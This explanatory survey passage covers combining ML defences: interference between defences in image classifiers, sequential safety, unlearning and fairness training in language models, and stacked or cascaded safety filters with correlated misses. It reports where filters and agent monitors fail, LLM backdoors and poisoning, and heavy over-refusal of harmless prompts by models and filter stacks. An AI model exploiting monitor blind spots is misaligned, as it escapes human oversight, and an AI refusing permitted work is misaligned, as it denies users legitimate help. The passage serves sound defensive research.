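Landseer runs each defence in its own container, a package that holds the program and the software it needs. A scheduler lists every valid combination and order, and reuses the results of steps that several combinations share. If 50 combinations begin by removing the same outliers, Landseer needs to remove them only once.

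To find the cause of a change, Landseer arranges the results in an interference graph for each defence. Each node in the graph is a combination. Vertical links add one defence, and horizontal links connect combinations that contain the same defences in a different order. Suppose an engineer wants to know what outlier removal (A) does when combined with adversarial training (B) and pruning (C):

1. Compare ABC with BC, the same combination without A. If no metric changes by more than the threshold, there is nothing to explain.
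2. If a metric does change, compare the smaller combinations in the same way: AB with B, and AC with C.
3. If the comparison of AC with C also shows a change, trace the problem to that pair. If neither smaller combination does, the problem needs all three defences.

This search can find conflicts among three defences that Def\Con's pairwise check can't detect. Sharma and colleagues sort the results into pairwise interference, ordering interference, and global interference, in which a defence affects others wherever it appears.

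They found that eight of 15 pairs of defences conflicted and seven worked. Their results for 13 of the pairs agreed with at least one of five earlier studies. The conflicts include adversarial training followed by pruning, which they tested with a different pruning method from Duddu and colleagues. This supports the view that Def\Con's most serious error is not limited to one program. They also tested the missing pair, DP-SGD followed by pruning, and found no conflict, as Def\Con would predict.

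Across all 15 pairs, Def\Con's steps accept the seven that worked but reject only two of the eight that conflicted, for a balanced accuracy of 62.5%. Both rejected pairs involve a watermark, as in the earlier tests.

That score isn't directly comparable with the 81% or 90%, because Sharma and colleagues define a conflict more strictly. They count a significant drop in any metric, including clean accuracy, which Def\Con isn't designed to predict.

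### Stage and order effects

The stage at which a defence acts can determine whether it works well with others. Pruning after adversarial training caused a conflict, but Sharma and colleagues found that deleting outliers before adversarial training strongly improved both defences. Hu and colleagues had found that deleting suspected outliers first slightly reduced robustness on CIFAR-100 with wrong labels, so the benefit may depend on the data and on how outliers are detected.

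They also combined adversarial training with an autoencoder, a network that cleans each image before it reaches the classifier. The combination gave much higher robust accuracy than either defence alone. As with other stacks of evasion defences, this result would be strong evidence only if the attack was designed with both defences in mind.

The order of outlier removal and watermarking mattered only when the model had another defence, and it mainly affected the watermark. With adversarial training or pruning added, removing outliers first made the watermark much stronger. One possible reason is that outlier removal deletes some of the watermarked images if it comes second. The remaining images may be enough for an ordinary model to learn the watermark, but too few for the watermark to survive another defence. Def\Con would accept either order, since both defences act before training and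 each changes only some of the records.

Sharma and colleagues report that defences applied before or during training interfered with others in more than 95% of their combinations. They conclude that defences applied later may be easier to combine. The high rate may partly reflect their thresholds. They counted any change above 2% as interference, but treated differences of up to 3% as normal variation between runs when checking each defence against its published results. A large combination also has several metrics, each of which could cross the threshold by chance.

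Adding dataset inference or explanations to a combination of five defences appeared to raise robust accuracy strongly. Neither changes the model or its answers, so neither should affect how well the model resists attacks, and the gain probably comes from the testing procedure. Such results are hard to check because Sharma and colleagues publish the direction and rough size of each change instead of the scores.

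### Where the two sets of results disagree

Sharma and colleagues found conflicts in three pairs that Def\Con predicts are compatible: dataset inference with adversarial training, dataset inference with DP-SGD, and explanations with adversarial training.

The two fingerprint pairs matter most for Def\Con's score, because they are among the eight earlier pairs. The labels for both came from Szyller and Asokan, who had found that the fingerprint remained highly significant. If both pairs are really conflicts, Def\Con accepts two of three working pairs and rejects three of five conflicting ones:

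$$\frac12\left(\frac23+\frac35\right)\approx 63\%$$

The evidence is stronger for adversarial training than for DP-SGD. Sharma and colleagues used the same types of adversarial training and fingerprint as Duddu and colleagues. Waheed and colleagues, whose team includes Duddu and Szyller, also cite a 2023 study by Szyller and others in which fingerprints based on decision boundaries, such as dataset inference, failed with adversarial training. Relabelling only this pair would give Def\Con a score of 75%.

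Sharma and colleagues object that Szyller and Asokan reported only the fingerprint's results for this pair, not robust accuracy. That omission doesn't matter much, since reading a fingerprint can't make the model less robust. The disagreement more likely comes from how each team measured success. Szyller and Asokan accepted any p-value up to 0.001, no matter how much the fingerprint had weakened. Landseer checks for changes in a confidence score, so it can report a conflict even if the fingerprint would still convince a court.

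For DP-SGD, the privacy budgets make the disagreement harder to explain. Sharma and colleagues trained with $\varepsilon=50$, while Szyller and Asokan used $\varepsilon=3$. A looser budget needs less noise, which should make the fingerprint easier to preserve. The results could differ because of the network, the clipping norm or the measure of success. Finding the cause would require repeating both tests with the same settings.

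The dispute over explanations is smaller than it appears. Duddu and colleagues used DeepLift on small networks, while Sharma and colleagues used a related method, DeepSHAP, on ResNet-20. The rise in explanation error on Fashion-MNIST already suggested a conflict, and Duddu and colleagues' rule should have counted it.

A model owner who wants both robustness and a fingerprint may be able to use an autoencoder that cleans inputs instead of adversarial training. When Sharma and colleagues made this substitution, neither defence lost any protection.

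### Side effects that depend on the setting

The last step of Def\Con requires an engineer to know whether a defence reduces a risk it wasn't designed for. Waheed and colleagues' tests with their AMULET library show that a single yes-or-no answer can be misleading.

Def\Con's table lists DP-SGD as reducing backdoors. In the language-model test described earlier, DP-SGD stopped a backdoor planted in 0.1% of the training records but not one planted in 5%. DP-SGD also suppressed Szyller and Asokan's watermark, which used 100 images, about 0.2% of the data. Duddu and colleagues used watermarks covering 10% of the images but never tested one with DP-SGD. Def\Con rejects combining DP-SGD with either size of watermark, but the larger one might survive.

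A defence designed for the risk can be much more consistent. Waheed and colleagues also tested ONION, a filter that uses a language model to detect and delete out-of-place words. With ONION, the success rate of the same type of backdoor stayed between about 7% and 8%, whether the attacker had poisoned six records or 3,367. Def\Con's last step treats both kinds of protection alike.

Other side effects varied between datasets. Waheed and colleagues copied adversarially trained models by querying them, then measured fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy agreed with the original. On LFW, a set of face photographs, fidelity rose from 88% to almost 100% as they increased the perturbation budget from 0.01 to 0.1. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 84% to 79% and then rose to 87%.

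They suggest that adversarial training may make models easier to steal by making their decision boundaries more predictable. But clean accuracy on LFW fell from 81% to 66% over the same range, so the copies were matching an increasingly inaccurate model. An inaccurate model can be easy to copy if it gives most inputs the same answer, but the copy is then of little use.

Adversarial training had no clear effect on attempts to infer a person's race or sex. Deleting outliers hardly changed how closely a copy matched the original, but deleting 10% of the training records lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.65% to 75.35%.

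AMULET can't evaluate the ten pairs missing from Def\Con's test, because it doesn't yet support using two defences during training. It can help an engineer fill in Def\Con's table for a particular dataset, but this requires some of the training that prediction is meant to make unnecessary.

### Attackers who help each other

All these tests evaluate one defence at a time. For instance, they measure robustness with adversarial examples, and privacy with a privacy budget or a membership inference attack. A combination of defences could pass every test and still fail against attackers who work together.

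In a 2026 paper on colluding adversaries, Duddu and colleagues study how one attack can strengthen another. In the first type of collusion, one attacker tampers with the training data and another uses the finished model. For example, poisoning can make a model memorise more, which makes it easier to tell whose data was in the training set. In the second type, both attackers act after training, and the first obtains information the second needs, such as details of the model or its training data.

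According to Aalto University, the framework predicts collusion from factors that the first attack changes and the second depends on. The team's earlier approach to side effects of defences was similar. Duddu and colleagues used the framework to predict five unexplored cases of collusion and tested these predictions in experiments.

At the hospital, a supplier of doctored X-rays could help an outsider find out whose scans were in the training data. A backdoor test would check only whether the trigger works, and an ordinary privacy test would use a model trained on clean data, so neither would measure how much the poisoning had increased the leak. Sharma and colleagues explicitly assume that combining the defences against each attack also works against combined attacks, and the research on collusion gives a reason to test that assumption.

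Differential privacy offers some protection here because its guarantee covers every dataset, including a poisoned one. Poisoning can increase the leak only up to the limit set by $\varepsilon$. That limit is strict at $\varepsilon=1$, but at the $\varepsilon=50$ used in Landseer it allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of about $5\times10^{21}$, so any real protection depends on how well the model resists the attacks tried against it.

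## Combining defences in large language models

Developers often add defences to a large language model after its main training. A company might train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, then remove someone's private data from it, and later make it less prone to stereotypes. As with image classifiers, a later step can overwrite an earlier one. The company can instead leave the model unchanged and use filters to check each request and answer.

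These defences can lower a model's scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and can make it refuse harmless requests, such as a chemistry student's homework question. Ordinary test scores may not reflect these needless refusals, so researchers measure them separately.

### Adding one defence after another

In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng and colleagues applied pairs of defences in sequence to six open models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

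| Risk | Defence | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | DPO | Trains the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones |
| Safety | CAT | Adversarial training that perturbs the numbers representing the input words |
| Privacy | NPO | Makes the answers to be forgotten less likely |
| Privacy | RMU | Scrambles the model's internal response to the content to be forgotten |
| Fairness | Unbias | Unlearns stereotyped associations |
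| Fairness | TV | Subtracts a parameter change that had made a copy of the model more biased |

Safety risk is the share of 404 dangerous prompts that get a harmful answer. To measure privacy risk, the researchers taught every model facts about fictitious authors, then measured how much of each answer the model could still complete after a defence meant to remove those facts. Fairness risk is the distance from an even split between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. Each of the six defences can come before any of the four that address a different risk, which gives 24 ordered pairs per model and 144 in all.

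Let $M_0$ be the starting model, $M_1$ the model after the first defence and $M_2$ the model after both. If $S_1$ is the risk that the first defence addresses, the relative regression rate is

$$\text{RRR}=\frac{S_1(M_2)-S_1(M_1)}{S_1(M_0)-S_1(M_1)}$$

A rate of 0.3 means the second defence reversed 30% of the first one's improvement. A negative rate means the second defence reduced the first risk further. Meng and colleagues count a conflict when the second defence lowers its own target risk but raises the risk targeted by the first defence.

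| Model | Sequence | First risk at the start | After one defence | After both | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | DPO, then RMU | 0.654 | 0.467 | 0.525 | 0.31 |
| Llama, 1B | RMU, then DPO | 0.704 | 0.072 | 0.036 | −0.06 |
| Gemma, 2B | DPO, then NPO | 0.569 | 0.405 | 0.519 | 0.70 |
| Gemma, 7B | DPO, then NPO | 0.659 | 0.267 | 0.144 | −0.31 |

The first two rows show that order matters. RMU weakened the Llama model's safety training when applied after DPO, but in the reverse order DPO made the private data slightly harder to extract. The last two rows show that the model matters too, since the same sequence reversed most of the safety gain in one Gemma model and added to it in the other.

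Of the 144 sequences, 57 were conflicts: 30 of the 48 that began with fairness, 18 of the 48 that began with safety and 9 of the 48 that began with privacy. In 19 of the conflicts, the second defence reversed less than 5% of the first one's gain, while in ten it reversed more than half. Meng and colleagues trained each sequence only once, so the smallest conflicts could disappear in another run.

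CAT accounts for much of the damage to fairness. It weakened fairness in all 12 sequences where it followed a fairness defence, reversing between 19% and 72% of the gain. DPO weakened it in five of 12. CAT's learning rate was 200 times DPO's, which may partly explain the difference.

The low count for privacy may be partly due to the test, because the models had only just learned the facts about fictitious authors and almost any further training might erase them. CAT isn't a privacy defence, but on its own it lowered the privacy risk of the small Llama model from 0.70 to 0.14.

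A general loss of ability doesn't explain the conflicts, because no sequence lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by more than about three points. But Meng and colleagues don't report how often the models refused harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. The larger Qwen model gave no harmful answers after TV and CAT, and MMLU doesn't measure how many harmless requests it also refused.

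Other research has found similar side effects. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of training on people's preferences, cites evidence that such training can increase stereotyping and weaken privacy. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) made models refuse cybersecurity requests less often, which also changed how a Mistral model handled other safety topics. One alternative to training in sequence is to teach several goals at once. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) does this by mixing privacy examples into the preference data.

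### How a later defence undoes an earlier one

Meng and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' activations, the numbers that each layer computes while processing a text. They studied 11 of the sequences in four steps:

1. Find a direction in the activations that represents the risk. For safety, this is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones.
2. Push the activations along this direction and check that the model leans further towards the risky response.
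3. In the defended model, reset the activations along this direction to their values before the defence. If the risk rises, the defence depends partly on that change.
4. Compare how far each defence shifts the activations along the first risk's direction.

If $a$ is the shift from the first defence and $b$ the further shift from the second, their score for the last step is

$$\text{RDC}=\frac{\sum ab}{\sum a^2}$$

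The sums cover test examples and, in all but one case, the layers that both defences depend on. If the first defence shifts an activation by −2 and the second shifts it back by 1, the score is −0.5.

The score was negative in all eight sequences where the first protection weakened and positive in the three where it didn't, but its size was a poor guide to how much protection was lost. DPO followed by NPO on the small Gemma model scored −0.05 but lost 70% of the safety gain, while NPO followed by CAT on the larger Qwen model scored −1.32 and lost less than 5% of the privacy gain. Opposing shifts are therefore probably only one of several causes, and we can't estimate how common they are from 11 selected cases.

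The proposed repair, Conflict-Triggered Directional Retention (CTDR), adds a penalty to the second defence's training loss $\mathcal L_2$. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the new loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_2+\lambda\sum_\ell w_\ell\,\frac{\sum_x\max\left(0,-a_\ell(x)\,b_\ell(x)\right)^2}{\sum_x a_\ell(x)^2}$$

The index $\ell$ runs over the layers that support the first defence, and $w_\ell$ is larger for layers on which that defence depends more. The penalty applies only when the second defence opposes the first one's shift, so the model can still change in other ways. Meng and colleagues tested the penalty on six conflicts with $\lambda=1$.

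| Model | Sequence | RRR without repair | RRR with repair | Second defence's gain kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | DPO, then RMU | 0.310 | −0.053 | 99.5 |
| Llama, 1B | DPO, then NPO | 0.228 | −0.434 | 97.8 |
| Gemma, 2B | DPO, then NPO | 0.697 | 0.000 | 96.9 |
| Gemma, 7B | CAT, then NPO | 0.222 | −0.439 | 100.0 |
| Qwen, 7B | NPO, then CAT | 0.045 | 0.000 | 100.5 |
| Qwen, 7B | Unbias, then CAT | 0.526 | −0.077 | 100.9 |

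The repair removed all six conflicts and barely weakened the second defence. Meng and colleagues didn't compare it with simpler options, such as repeating some of the first defence's training during the second. The penalty also requires examples of the first risk. If the first defence removed private data, the developer would have to keep some of that data to stop the second defence from undoing the removal.

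### Stacked filters and shared errors

Filters avoid this kind of conflict because they don't change the model's parameters. A common arrangement is to block a request if any filter flags it. Suppose each of three filters misses 10% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of good requests.

| Filters | Attacks missed | Good requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 1% |
| Three with independent errors | 0.1³ = 0.1% | 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3% |
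| Three with identical errors | 10% | 1% |

Real filters usually fall between the last two rows. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two filters that miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of attacks:

$$P(\text{both miss})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, a correlation of 0.5 raises the share that both miss from 1% to 5.5%. Shared errors on harmless requests help preserve usefulness, because filters that wrongly block the same requests inconvenience fewer people. An ideal set of filters would therefore miss different attacks but wrongly block the same harmless requests.

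The wrongful blocking rate can be much higher than 1%. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety filters, one of the better-balanced filters missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones. Three such filters with independent errors would together block about a quarter of safe prompts.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured shared errors in systems that check an AI agent's actions before they run. The test included 560 actions that a filter should block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. Both judges missed the same 5.2% of actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, which implies an error correlation of about 0.43. A list of 174 text patterns missed 13.4% alone but only 1.3% when combined with one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

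Using judges from different companies helped little in Yang's tests, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer. Errors also overlap more between accurate models, so replacing a weak judge with a strong one may reduce the variety among judges. A different kind of filter looks more promising if it suits the task. The text patterns missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a set that included cloud and database tasks, for which nobody had written rules.

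A filter's accuracy alone doesn't show how much it adds to a stack of defences. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule list's own miss rate fell by a fifth, but the full stack caught no more harmful actions because the judges were already catching the ones the new rules caught. Yang's tests used a fixed set of actions, so they don't show how well a stack would resist an adaptive attacker.

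### Needless refusals in a full stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven defences around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and attacked them with a search program that used knowledge of the defences. They also sent 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones. They counted refusals from both the filters and the model.

| Safeguards | Successful attacks (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
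|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 8 |
| Guard model only | 3 | 26 |
| The other six | 57 | 82 |
| All seven | 2 | 83 |

The guard model, a separate language model trained to recognise unsafe text, provided nearly all the protection. Adding the other six safeguards more than tripled needless refusals and made no measurable difference to protection. However, the guard model's effectiveness depended on the attack. A second kind of attack succeeded against it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

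Testing the safeguards separately underestimated how many harmless prompts the full stack would refuse. In separate tests, the safeguards refused 60 of the 100 harmless prompts between them. The total would have been 81 if their errors had been independent, so the errors overlapped more than chance would predict. That overlap should have kept refusals down, but the full stack refused 83 prompts, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change how the model produces its answer, one by adding instructions and the other by combining answers to altered copies of the prompt. Together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. Of another 400 harmless prompts chosen to test excessive caution, the full stack refused 398.

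These prompts are harder than ordinary requests, so the percentages don't predict refusals in everyday use. But they show why an owner needs to test the assembled system, and so does *The Price of Safety* (2026). When it stacked four defences for an AI agent's memory, one of them lost access to the stored data and failed on every question until the researchers fixed it.

It can also be hard to tell which part of a system caused a refusal, since the model's training makes it refuse some requests even without a filter. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that the filter caused between 0% and 99% of the refusals credited to it, depending on the test setting. The filter's refusals are simple to separate from the model's, because a request that the filter blocks never gets the model's own answer.

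### Filters that run only when needed

Running several large filters on every request is expensive. A cascade reduces the cost by using a cheap filter first and sending only suspicious requests to a better one. Suppose the first filter misses 1% of attacks and flags 10% of good requests, while the second misses 10% and wrongly blocks 1%. If the system blocks only what both flag and their errors are independent, it misses 10.9% of attacks but blocks just 0.1% of good requests. The average cost per request is

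$$c_1+q\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the two filters and $q$ is the share of requests that reach the second. If the first filter costs a third as much as the second and passes on 10% of requests, the cascade costs 43% as much as running the second filter on everything. An attack that gets past the first filter never reaches the second, so the owner has to set the first one to flag generously.

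Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses cascades to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The final design starts with a probe, a very small classifier that reads activations the main model has already computed, so running it takes almost no extra computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the scores from both.

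| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first design (%) | Real requests refused (%) | Serious failures per million test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073 | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 0.038 | 8.9 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and filter combined | 3.5 | 0.050 | 5.1 |

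The final design used one-eighth as much computation as the third but refused slightly more requests. Most of the fall from the 0.38% refusal rate reported in 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues emphasise, came before the changes in the table, since their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests. The evidence for better protection in the last row is thin, because the final design had one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts and the third design's failure rate would have produced fewer than two.

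The probe and a separate classifier made less correlated errors than two separate classifiers did. This helps to explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, and it fits Yang's finding that different kinds of filter complement each other better than similar ones do.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested a similar system for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe classifies prompts that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless, and a language model handles only the uncertain ones. The combined system had a lower error score than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. The score counts a wrongly flagged ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because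 real attacks are rare.

According to *Exstill* (2026), which reviews how laboratories screen requests, Anthropic's filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model in an early evaluation, and the company later estimated the extra cost at about 1%. Monitoring can still be expensive when it covers more than a few kinds of request. OpenAI checks every tool use by its Astra model in external deployment for signs of misaligned behaviour, which it says takes significant computing power.

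### Refusals that fall on particular users

A defence with a low average refusal rate can still have a high one for people who work on sensitive subjects. The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a harder test. Larger filters generally made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones were too weak at chemistry. Kramár and colleagues found a similar difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts but 14% of harmless questions about computer security.

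The model itself can cause the same problem without any filter. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how Claude models respond when asked to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of the harmless sequences and 82.8% of the toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused far fewer harmless sequences (6.6%) and only slightly fewer toxins (76.4%). Claude Haiku 4.5 did not refuse any sequences of either kind.

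Retraining a filter to be less cautious can weaken it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe and trained a filter for model answers on them. This halved the rate of false alarms, but the share of unsafe answers that the filter caught fell by 17 percentage points because it had begun to treat whole topics as safe. The paper then paired every safe example with an unsafe answer to the same prompt, similar in length and wording, so that the filter had to learn what made the unsafe one harmful.
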